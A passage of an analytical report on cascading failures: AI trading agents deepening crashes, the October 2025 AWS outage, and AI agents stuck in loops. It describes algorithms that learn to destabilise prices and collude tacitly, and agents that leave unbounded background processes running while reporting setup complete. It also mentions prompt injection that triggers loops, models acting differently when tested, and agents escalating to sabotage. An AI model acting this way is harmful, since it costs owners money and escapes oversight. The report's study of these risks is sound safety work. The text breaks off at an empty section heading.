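The formula assumes that prices fall in proportion to sales. Kohli's main simulation instead uses a pattern researchers have found in real markets, in which selling four times as much moves the price only about twice as far. The gain then shrinks as selling grows, and the loop dies out. Kohli also ran a version with proportional price effects in which all agents followed the automatic selling rules. Even with agents managing 20% of the market, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, enough to enlarge a fall by about 6%.

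The joint selling in this simulation therefore seems to be mostly a correlated response, with little added by the feedback loop. However, the simulation advances one day at a time, so it cannot include loops that run in seconds, like those in the flash crash.

### How much the agents deepened a crash

In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' trading lowered the share index by at least 0.6% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Ordinary volatility barely changed, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the risk.

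Kohli also compared the agents with a slower automated adviser with the same views that reviewed each client about once a month, on staggered dates. The agents' worst joint selling was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the adviser's. These ratios are rough because each comes from only three runs. For a 5% market share, the estimate was 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79.

In another test, Kohli replayed real crashes with agents added. In 2020, the 20 companies' shares fell by 39.7% on average from peak to trough. With agents managing 10% of the market, the simulated fall was about 48%. The simulation may overstate the agents' effect, because the real 2020 prices already reflect any selling by automated funds.

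### Which remedies reduced joint selling

Kohli tested remedies by rerunning the same simulated markets with one change at a time. The table shows how much each change affected the worst joint selling, with margins of error in brackets.

| Remedy | Change in joint selling |
| --- | --- |
| Ten equally popular AI providers | 0% (±5) |
| Much more personalised advice | +6% (±3) |
| Large random variations in each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
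| Spreading trades over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A cap on agents' combined trading after it passes 20% of daily volume | −35% (±4) |
| Varied settings for the automatic selling rules | −52% (±6) |
| The last three remedies together | −63% (±4) |

Using more AI providers did not help because agents' views mostly determine which shares they prefer. An agent that dislikes one company sells its shares and buys another's, which does not lower the whole market. The market falls when many agents reduce their total investments at once, and in the simulation the automatic rules cause them to do so. If each client's agent sells at a slightly different level of volatility, the sales no longer happen at the same time.

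A variety of providers does help when one provider makes a mistake. Kohli gave the agents of a single provider a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by about 1% when 80% of clients used that provider, and by about 0.2% when only 10% did.

The three successful remedies had no measurable cost to clients when combined. The cap limited trading on only 0.7% of days when used with the other two, compared with 14.6% on its own.

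This kind of cap depends on the total of all agents' trades, which no single firm has. Kohli proposes that firms add up their clients' trades with a cryptographic method that reveals only the total, with random noise added to protect individuals. In simulations scaled to ten million clients, a cap based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact total. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on many extra days. The total could trigger a circuit breaker, but it would not show investigators which agent sold first.

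All these results come from a model, and Kohli acknowledges that trading by such agents does "not yet exist at scale". The simulation represents other investors only through the effect of agents' trades on prices.

### Algorithms that exploit trend followers

Kohli's agents make a fall worse while trying to protect their clients. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines trading algorithms that can profit from making prices less stable. Its simulated market includes speculators with good information about a share's value, trend followers who buy after prices rise, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct prices.

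Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $105. The speculators buy together and push the price to $110. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, which lets the speculators sell at a high price. As the speculators sell, the price drops back towards $105, and the trend followers lose money. The dollar figures are illustrative, but the simulated algorithms learned to push a price too far and then sell. In slides about the work, Goldstein (2026) describes the reversal as "crash-like".

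The speculators are reinforcement-learning programs, not language models. They try different trades in different market conditions and keep a table of the expected profit from each. A simpler version only reacts to past results. The version that produced these price swings can also plan by accounting for how a trade now will change its opportunities later.

The programs coordinated without exchanging messages. In a related study by the same researchers, simpler programs learned to trade less aggressively, and all earned more as a result. When there was little random trading, the prospect of retaliation kept this going. If one program traded too much, the price would cross a threshold and the others would respond aggressively. Goldstein says that a similar but more complex mechanism supports the price swings. Regulators investigating collusion usually look for communication or intent, and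 they might find neither in such a case.

Goldstein argues that the results should apply to real markets because the algorithms do not know whether they are in an experiment. This avoids a common problem with experiments on people, who may act differently when they know they are being studied, but the simulated market could still differ from a real one, for example in how much money arbitrageurs have. The argument is also weaker for language models, because Breeden cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

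Such algorithms could also exploit AI agents built on language models. Kohli cites Chen and colleagues, who found that language models' forecasts extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as people's do. An agent that traded on these forecasts would tend to buy after a rise, much like a trend follower. Neither Kohli nor the Wharton study tested language-model agents against planning algorithms.

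### Warnings from the Bank of England

In her June speech, Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded similarly to the same triggers, especially if their goals had drifted from the original ones. The Bank of England was working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank of England had in April rejected a parliamentary committee's claim that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI.

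Breeden said this research could also explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a "meltdown". She did not propose a specific rule. She also suggested studying whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Reuters still saw a potential change of approach, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient (Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*).

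In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). On 11 November 2026, Hall gave a speech called *Principals and Agents*. He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee's own assessment, later that month, covered both agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across firms.

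A kill switch that stopped only AI agents could remove buyers while other traders kept selling, as happened in 2010 when many firms separately paused trading. Exchanges would need to know which orders came from AI agents to use such a switch.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier argues that agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to predict the agents. He recommends a different safeguard, dividing markets into segments in a way that preserves a human fallback.

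### Whether agents could steady prices

AI agents could also make crashes smaller. An agent that values a share above its price has a reason to buy while others sell, and it may act sooner than a person could, as simpler programs probably did when the E-Mini recovered in 2010. Kohli notes that arbitrageurs who trade against the AI advisers could dampen the advisers' joint selling, though they could also sell ahead of them.

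Kohli's replay of the 2008 financial crisis offers limited support for this view. The agents sold early and bought again as volatility eased, before the market reached its lowest point. With agents managing 10% of the market, the total fall was about 1.5 percentage points smaller than without them. But at one point during the crisis, their trading had pushed prices down by about 6%.

Agents can steady prices only if enough of them are willing and able to buy during a fall. The speculators in the Wharton simulation had information about the share's true value, yet they learned to push the price away from it because that was more profitable. An agent that would otherwise buy may also have to follow a rule that limits its client's losses. Such a rule can be sensible for each client, but it may force the agent to sell when buyers are most needed.

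## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Much of the internet failed on 20 October 2025 because of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The outage began in AWS's northern Virginia region, a group of data centres, and lasted about 14 and a half hours. It disrupted Signal, Slack, Zoom and thousands of other websites and apps, according to Gergely in *What caused the large AWS outage?*. AWS owned and logged nearly every system in the chain of failures, whereas no single organisation had a record of the whole flash crash.

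AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* came out three days later, far sooner than the regulators' report on the flash crash. But a company that owns the logs can still be slow to explain an outage, and Gergely notes that AWS took four months after a similarly large event in 2023.

### How an address record became empty

Programs find each other through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of the computers behind it. If DNS returns no address for a service, new connections fail even when the service is working.

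DynamoDB, AWS's database service, uses hundreds of load balancers in each region to spread incoming requests across many servers. Their addresses and capacities change often, so AWS automated the DNS updates. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers and each one's share of the traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans to DNS. The copies run in separate locations in case one fails, and they use a lock so that only one changes a given DNS name at a time. A copy that finds the name locked waits and tries again.

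On the night of 19 October, one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row. Its waits between attempts put it far behind the others, as the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained in a talk that Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* transcribes. The chain then ran as follows:

1. The delayed Enactor had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but only once, before it started. In the meantime, the Planner wrote many newer plans.
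2. A second Enactor applied one of the newest plans and started a routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are many generations old.
3. The delayed Enactor finally got the lock for DynamoDB's main name in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and so removed every address from the record.

The engineers had expected an Enactor to apply a slightly outdated plan now and then, and the next update would normally correct it. This time, the next update failed because the previous plan no longer existed. Whenever an Enactor changed the record, it had to save a link to the previous plan so that engineers could undo a bad update, and the code could not handle a missing plan.

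The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The responsible team alone received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but Howard said in his talk that engineers overlooked it among the others. The engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. Many of their repair tools relied on the Enactor, the program that had failed, so they had to correct the record by hand. They restored it at 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes as stored copies of the empty answer expired.

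### Why recovery took almost 12 more hours

The first repair took 2 hours and 37 minutes. By then, the fault had spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. An EC2 program called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease, a temporary record of control, on each physical server. To maintain the leases, it has to check each server every few minutes. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the DynamoDB outage. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. Customers who tried to start one received an "insufficient capacity" error, even though AWS had the machines.

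When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and says it had no established recovery procedure. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m., every server had a lease again.

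This repair released hours of delayed changes to the next system, Network Manager, which sends each new virtual server the settings it needs to communicate. Network Manager began to fall behind at 6:21 a.m., so customers could start new servers but often could not connect to them. The delays lasted until 10:36 a.m.

Delays in delivering network settings to new servers also disrupted Network Load Balancer, a service that spreads traffic across customers' servers. Its automatic health checks tested new servers before their settings had arrived. The service removed servers from DNS when they failed a check and restored them when they passed the next. This switching increased the load on the health-check system and slowed it down. The late checks triggered another safeguard, which took capacity in whole locations out of use. Some applications no longer had enough capacity for their traffic.

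Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 a.m. and switched off the automatic removal of capacity at 9:36, which ended the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m. Removing faulty servers is normally sensible, but in this case the checks misidentified which servers were faulty.

AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, because the same sequence could have occurred in any region. By Howard's account, AWS finished doing this at 5:38 a.m., nearly six hours after the record became empty. While they were off, AWS could not add DynamoDB capacity automatically, but it could manage without that for a while. Engineers had a fix by 22 October and had the automation running everywhere again by 28 October.

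Some effects lasted longer than the main outage. Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose login credentials have expired. While EC2 could not start new machines, these replacements stalled and left some customers' databases unavailable. AWS restored the last of these databases at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after it had repaired the DNS record.

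### Metastable failure

The collapse of the lease system fits a pattern called metastable failure, in which a brief trigger overloads a system and the overload continues after the trigger is gone. Here the trigger, the loss of DynamoDB, ended at 2:25 a.m., but the renewal attempts kept the lease system overloaded until engineers intervened. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework, based on years of experience with large systems.

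*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 21 apparent metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports. They included at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade. Retries, which are repeated attempts after a request fails, sustained more than half of the 21 failures. The reports often lacked detail, so classifying the failures required judgement.

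They also caused such a failure deliberately. They sent a database about 6,200 requests a second from a program that retried up to four times, then cut the main server's processing power by 80%. The database recovered from a nine-second cut, but after a ten-second cut it completed about 90% fewer requests than before and did not recover during the experiment. When the program sent about 30% fewer requests, the database also recovered from the ten-second cut.

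Because of this sensitivity, the trigger alone is a poor explanation for an outage. The same short fault may be harmless on a quiet day and cause an outage lasting hours on a busy one.

### A worked example with three retries

In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulate a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. For 200 seconds, the load rises to 20 requests a second. The queue then grows by about 10 requests a second, so after nine seconds roughly 90 are waiting. A new request now waits about nine seconds, so clients start to time out and retry.

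When the load returns to 9.5 requests a second, the queue is still full. If every attempt times out, each request produces four attempts, so the server receives 9.5 × 4 = 38 attempts a second. It spends most of its time answering attempts that have already timed out. In the simulation, the queue was still full 600 seconds after the spike ended. Reducing the load to 8 requests a second let the server recover quickly.

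The limit of three retries ends the chain that each request starts, but the overload continues because every new request joins a queue that earlier retries have filled, and times out too.

Huang and colleagues give a formula for a load from which a system will always recover once the trigger ends. This load is the system's capacity divided by the largest factor by which retries can multiply the load. In this example, it is 10 / 4 = 2.5 requests a second. The simulated server could recover at 8 requests a second because the formula covers the worst case. Operators rarely leave that much capacity idle, because running closer to the limit is cheaper.

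Retries can also multiply from one program to the next. If a request passes through three programs in a row and each retries three times after its first attempt, the system at the end may receive 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts.

### How to limit retries

A common way to limit retries is exponential backoff, in which a client waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. This gives the server time to catch up. Adding some random variation to the delays keeps clients that failed together from returning together. During Google's June 2025 cloud outage, many copies of a program without randomized backoff restarted at once and overloaded the database they relied on, according to Google's report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced. Recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

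Longer delays between retries do not reduce the number of attempts if each client still retries three times. They work best when the overload is short. They can also have side effects, because the delayed Enactor fell behind partly from waiting longer between its own retries.

A retry budget limits retries to a share of all requests. In the worked example, a budget of 10% would allow 9.5 × 1.1 = 10.45 requests a second, still more than the server can handle. A budget of 5% would allow 9.975, just below its capacity, but a queue of 90 requests would take about an hour to clear. The budget has to be small enough for the server's spare capacity, which clients usually don't know.

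The server can shed load, which means rejecting or delaying some requests so that it can complete the rest. Operators did this in more than half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied, but it is hard to know how much to shed. At Twitter, operators cut the load on one service to more than 20% below an earlier level, but its success rate kept falling. Shedding more load stopped the fall, but the rate stayed below its target until they restarted the service. In this loop, which did not depend on retries, waiting requests filled the computers' memory, so the software spent more time clearing memory and less time answering requests, and the queue grew longer as a result.

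Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) that the order in which a server handles requests can matter more than the load. In their model, retries fill the queue and the server wastes its capacity answering requests it has already answered. Handling new requests before retries removes the failure without making clients wait longer. They prove that, under the model's assumptions, such a failure requires a cycle of components that can destabilise each other. Engineers could therefore look for these cycles before an outage, although finding them all in a system as large as AWS would be difficult.

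After the outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single Network Load Balancer can remove when health checks fail. It also said it would slow incoming work to EC2's network system according to the length of the system's queue.

### What AWS's logs could not show

Even inside AWS, engineers had to line up megabytes of logs from three systems to find the order of events. The logs contained lines that engineers had added over the years for other purposes, and did not clearly show what caused what. The engineers used AWS's AI assistant, Amazon Q, which pointed to an error at 11:49:33 p.m. Howard said this error was an effect of the fault, since the record had already disappeared at 11:48, but it helped the engineers narrow their search.

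Outsiders had to rely on AWS's account of the outage. Gergely complained that the summary did not explain why one Enactor had slowed down or why the clean-up deleted a plan that was in use. Howard later explained much of this in a talk.

AWS's logs could not show how customers' own automated systems reacted. If a customer's program responded to the "insufficient capacity" error by requesting a different type of server, AWS would have a record of both requests but not of the rule that connected them. If the program instead moved the work to another cloud company, AWS would see only that the requests had stopped.

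AWS's records also omit most of the effects on the public. Gergely reports that the outage made Eight Sleep's mattresses unusable and kept British taxpayers out of the tax authority's website. Companies that used Atlassian's Statuspage could not update the pages that tell their customers about outages. For almost three hours, AWS customers could not open support cases, which are one of the usual ways AWS learns about such problems.

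An experiment in *RetryGuard* (2025) suggests what may have happened in some customers' systems. A small application used Lambda, AWS's service for running code on demand, to write to DynamoDB with AWS's default retry settings. In a retry storm, DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to stabilise and added more capacity than it needed, which raised its cost by about 20%. There seems to be no public count of customers that had such storms in October 2025.

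AWS promises to publish a summary after any outage that broadly and significantly affects customers, and to keep it available for at least five years. An investigator would need each customer's own logs to trace the cascade beyond what the summary covers.

### The outages of November 2026

Failures that happen close together do not always form a cascade. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a series of outages that began on 11 November, when Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights from taking off across the US for more than four hours. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had problems on 16 November, and Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems the next day.

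The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. The companies also gave different causes, with Microsoft blaming a hidden defect in a network fix, JPMorgan Chase a software bug and Apple an internal update. In the AWS outage, each failure had a known connection to the one before it, such as the lease system's dependence on DynamoDB. Nobody has reported such a connection between the November outages.

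Such a cluster can occur by chance. If outages of this size occurred independently and averaged three a week, there would be a week with seven or more about once every seven months. The real average is unknown, so this calculation shows only that a cluster is weak evidence that the outages are linked. Journalists may also be more likely to report smaller failures when outages are already in the news.

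Some of the outages could still share an indirect cause. AI tools have been finding security flaws in widely used software, and many organisations are rushing to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's systems had failed to restart properly after such patching. If several organisations had gone offline while patching the same flaw, their outages would be a correlated response rather than a cascade. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that it did not say what its network fix was for.

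## AI agents that keep replying to each other or to themselves

In the AWS outage, programs repeated steps that engineers had written, so the engineers could find the rule behind each loop in the code. An AI agent instead chooses its steps as it runs. Its software sends the conversation so far to a language model, which returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This feedback loop is intentional and normally ends when the model answers without requesting another tool. Sometimes it continues because one agent keeps responding to its own output or two agents keep responding to each other.

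### How these loops differ from those of simpler programs

Software that looks for repeated messages can miss a loop because agents can vary their wording. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* gives code for a detector that turns each tool request into a hash, like those researchers used to find reverts on Wikipedia, and stops the agent when the same hash appears twice in one conversation. But "Please confirm the sales figures" and "Can you confirm the sales figures?" have different hashes, so two agents could trade such requests indefinitely. The detector can also stop useful work, such as checking repeatedly whether a file has arrived. Anhaia suggests allowing more repeats for tools that an agent has good reason to call again.

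The model usually decides when a conversation is over, but its decision may have no effect. In one experiment, an agent called Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever someone new addressed it. Its software passed every new message to the model and gave the model no way to stop receiving them.

Agent loops also become more expensive as they run, because AI companies charge by the token (a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word) and each call typically sends the whole conversation again. If every round adds 500 tokens, the model processes 27,500 tokens over ten rounds and about 2.5 million over a hundred. The calls stop growing when the conversation reaches the longest text the model can read.

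An agent can also create a scheduled job or a background program that keeps running after the conversation ends. Someone who reads only the conversation would think the task was finished.

### Attempts to start a loop on purpose

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents, including Ash, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to make them fail over two weeks in February. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine. The agents had email accounts, could post on the chat service Discord and could change their own instructions. They used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. OpenClaw can start an agent without a person, either through a check-in every 30 minutes or a cron job (a task scheduled for set times).

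While setting up email, the researchers accidentally caused a loop by telling an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept answering emails it had already answered because, according to the web version of *Agents of Chaos*, the instruction had no stopping rule. The researchers first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, then restricted it to unread emails. Applying the weekly limit used for out-of-office notices would also have stopped the repeats, but it would have kept the agent from holding a normal conversation.

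The researchers became interested in loops after a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut down one of them, Flux. A person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages. The messages alone did not show whether the agents were in a feedback loop or a person kept restarting the conversation.

A researcher who did not own the agents then tried four times to cause a real loop. The first time, the researcher asked Ash to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked again at increasing intervals for about three minutes, and stopped.

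Next, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and watch that file for signs that it was out of date. Each check would therefore change the file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping rule, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly listed problems such as wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop later. But it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

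In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with that copy. Ash described the mistake accurately but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

The last attempt succeeded. The researcher told each agent to answer every message from the other with its thoughts and a follow-up question, and gave them an opening question about coordination. The agents kept talking and designed a set of rules for working together. Flux also created a cron job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

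This is weak evidence that agents drift into loops on their own. The instruction required one reply to every message, which set the branching ratio at 1. In two of the other attempts, the agents stopped without help. The study is better evidence that agents leave processes running. Ash and Flux both turned a short request into a process with no end, although the researchers say that agents rarely created cron jobs unless an owner told them to.

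The last attempt also shows that a stranger can make someone else's agents waste money. Shapira and colleagues cite related work by Zhang and colleagues, who caused endless loops with a success rate above 80% by using prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that an agent reads.

### Nine days or one hour

The two versions of the study differ on how long Ash and Flux kept talking. The February paper gives at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens. It describes the conversation as ongoing in one place, but in another it says the owner intervened after more than a week. The later web version gives about one hour on 8 February and no token count. In this version, the agents ended the conversation themselves by stopping their cron jobs.

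The February paper and the web version differ on how long the exchange lasted and on what ended it. If the February paper is right, the agents needed a person to stop them, but if the web version is right, they stopped on their own even though their instructions told them to answer every message.

The shorter figure is more credible. The web version links to the chat logs from that day, so readers can check it. The token count also fits an hour better, because 60,000 tokens over nine days is only about 280 an hour, or perhaps one message, which is very slow for two agents told to answer every message. But cron jobs often failed to run until the researchers upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, so long gaps were possible. Flux's job for checking messages might also have continued after the conversation ended, which could explain the longer figure, but that isn't in either version.

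The loop was cheap on either account. Anhaia lists a price of $15 per million output tokens for one of Anthropic's models, so 60,000 tokens would cost 90 cents.

### The story of the $47,000 conversation

Many articles and tutorials describe a far more expensive loop. In the usual version, a company ran four agents to research market data. Two of them kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days, and nobody noticed until a $47,000 bill arrived. *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days* (Goryachev, 2026) calls it "a real documented incident", but the retellings all seem to go back to one account by someone with a product to sell.

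Anhaia traces the story to an article on the blogging site Medium, which the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. Okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, identifies Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who made it public. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the original, attributes the system to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a platform to prevent such failures, and warns that the account is also a product pitch. The loop may well have happened, but nobody appears to have published the bill or a log of the conversation.

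The reported weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 also total only $25,658, which leaves $21,342 of the $47,000 unexplained. Okodi attributes the rest to infrastructure and computing costs that the original did not list separately. tianpan.co's *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* (2026) instead describes the whole $47,000 as the cost of running the models. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, Data Party THU's condensed repost of the original, says the bill reached $18,400 in the fourth week, "ultimately costing $47,000 before we shut it down". This could mean the agents kept running after that week, and at the same rate the unexplained $21,342 would cover about eight more days. But ZenML says the team stopped the agents in the fourth week.

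The loop also cannot explain all of the increase. If it ran for 11 days and ended at the end of the fourth week, it began in the third week, after costs had risen sevenfold. The original article describes another fault, in which agents loaded entire sets of documentation for each request and cost $1,350 a day instead of $30. It is unclear whether this happened in the same system.

A bill of this size is possible if the agents' conversation is long. At $3 per million tokens read, another price Anhaia lists, sending a 200,000-token conversation to a model costs 60 cents. Two agents would need about 78,000 such calls to spend $47,000, or one every 12 seconds for 11 days. With a 20,000-token conversation, they would need one call about every 1.2 seconds, which is probably too fast for two agents that take turns.

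The retellings differ on why the agents kept talking. ZenML says that one agent asked the other for help and the other asked for clarification. In tianpan.co's version, each agent treated the other as the right one to handle the request, so it passed the request on. Okodi describes an analysis agent and a verification agent but says these names are illustrative, while PolicyLayer presents an "Analyzer" and a "Verifier" as fact.

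The disagreement matters because the remedy depends on the cause. In Anhaia's version, the verifier kept asking the analyser to "please clarify section 3.2" in nearly the same words, so a hash would have revealed the loop on the second request. Neither ZenML's summary nor Okodi's account includes this detail. Okodi suggests that the analyser expanded its text in each round and the verifier then found new problems in it. A limit on the number of rounds would catch such a loop, but a hash would not.

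Other details have changed as the story spread. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, first says that all four agents were in the loop, then describes a loop between two. TinyFish dates the bill to January 2025 and attributes it to an engineer called "Dr. Artemis 'Artie' Deadlock", who is probably fictional. Several retellings date the loop to November 2025, but that is when the news coverage appeared. freeCodeCamp, a site with programming tutorials, adds a loop in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code that reportedly cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody had an exact bill.

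A more recent case has a better source, though the company is still unnamed. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays it from a report by Google Cloud and its security company Mandiant. A financial firm was using an agent to correct errors in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to fix the record and made over 15,000 paid API calls in less than an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. Only one agent was involved, and the result of each failed attempt prompted it to try again.

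### How researchers look for loops in code

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of thousands of agent projects to find out how many agents have no limit on looping. It defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tools or other agents "without an effective termination condition".

The word "effective" excludes two kinds of apparent limit. The first is an exit that depends on the model's own answer, because the model might never give that answer. The second is a limit that covers only part of the loop. For example, if an agent may take at most ten turns per attempt but a second program restarts it whenever its answer is unsatisfactory, the number of attempts is unlimited.

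The researchers built a tool, IAL-Scan, that reads a project's code without running it. It works in four steps:

1. It lists the model calls, tool calls, repeated sections, limits and places where the program adds to its stored messages.
2. It draws a graph of which steps can lead to which others. This includes connections made by agent toolkits, which often start one step after another without a direct instruction in the project's own code.
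3. It searches the graph for cycles that the agent can reach and that repeat a costly action or keep adding to stored data.
4. It checks whether a limit covers each whole cycle and reports those without one.

A language model then discards reports that look mistaken, and people review the rest.

One loop was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template. If the model returns neither text nor a tool request, the assistant adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. It can retry any number of times, and each retry makes the conversation longer.

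Such a loop can go unnoticed for a long time, and ordinary testing would probably miss it because the model would almost always answer on the first or second try. If each call has a probability p of returning an empty answer, independently of the others, the assistant makes 1/(1−p) calls on average, the same formula as for a branching chain. With p at 1%, it makes 1.01 calls per request. If a fault raises p to 99%, it makes 100, and if every answer is empty, it never stops on its own.

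IAL-Scan examined 6,549 GitHub projects and found 340 possible loops, which the language model narrowed to 74. Reviewers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects (about 0.7% of those examined). The most common types were unlimited retries (17), unlimited repeated tool use (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

The reviewers confirmed only that a loop could continue without limit, not that one ever had, so the 0.7% figure is not the share of agents that get stuck. Many of these loops may end after one or two rounds every time. The projects were also all public, written in Python, and had at least one user's mark of approval, so some may have few users and none represents a company's private code.

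The true number of unlimited loops could also be higher. A comparison with two other methods, which used language models to read the code, revealed seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the projects with possible loops, it found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases, because the language model did not always discard the same reports. The tool does not look for agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code, so it would probably have missed the conversation between Ash and Flux, which started with an instruction in a chat.

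### Turn limits and budgets

Popular agent toolkits already offer ways to limit loops. Hou and colleagues list maximum numbers of turns or steps in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and settings for ending a conversation in Microsoft's AutoGen. Developers may leave these limits out, set them too high or apply them to only part of a loop. The researchers recommend that toolkits set limits by default and apply them to the whole loop.

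A turn limit stops a loop even if every message is different, but the right limit is hard to choose. Anhaia's sample code stops an agent after ten model calls, which may be enough for a short search but too few for a long programming task. A limit high enough for the long task would also let a loop run longer.

A budget can instead reflect what a task is worth. Anhaia suggests 50 cents for a customer support conversation and $5 for research that a user has approved. The accounting agent spent about $3.33 per call and made roughly four calls a second. A budget of $100 would have stopped it after about 30 calls, or around seven seconds. In Anhaia's code, the software adds up the cost only after each call, so spending can exceed the budget by the price of one call.

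A budget limits a loop only if it stops the agent. Kelly distinguishes budget alerts, which notify people about money already spent, from enforced budgets, which block further calls until a person or a rule allows them. An alert on a Friday evening may not help until Monday. Branden Jenkins, head of the billing software company Maxio, told Fortune (2026) that $1,000 for one weekend of an agent's work was "pretty annoying", though not a lot of money. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, explains that Jenkins had set the agent's account to charge his card another $1,000 whenever the balance reached zero, so the balance did not limit the agent's spending.

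Developers also have to decide what happens when an agent reaches its limit. OpenAI's toolkit reports an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. If the surrounding program handles this error like any other by retrying, the agent starts over with a new count. LiteRAG, a project in Hou and colleagues' study, had a similar weakness because it ignored errors in a model's plans and kept requesting new ones until one worked.

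Scheduled jobs can avoid a turn limit in the same way, because the count restarts with each run, just as an email's hop count restarts with each new message. If an agent may make ten model calls per run and a job starts it every 30 minutes, it can make 480 calls a day for as long as the job exists. A daily budget for the whole account would limit the total, and an expiry date would end the job.

Neither kind of limit would have stopped Ash's two background programs, because they ran without calling a model. They used computing power rather than tokens, so they would not have appeared on the AI company's bill. The owner would have had to check the server's list of running programs to find them.

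## AI agents with conflicting tasks on a shared system

Ash and Flux wasted tokens in their conversation, but neither agent was trying to stop the other. Agents can do more harm when they have conflicting instructions and can change the same system. Wikipedia's bots undid each other's edits by repeating a fixed action, whereas an AI agent that finds its work undone can choose a stronger response. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which such responses escalated to sabotage.

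### Three agents and three target languages

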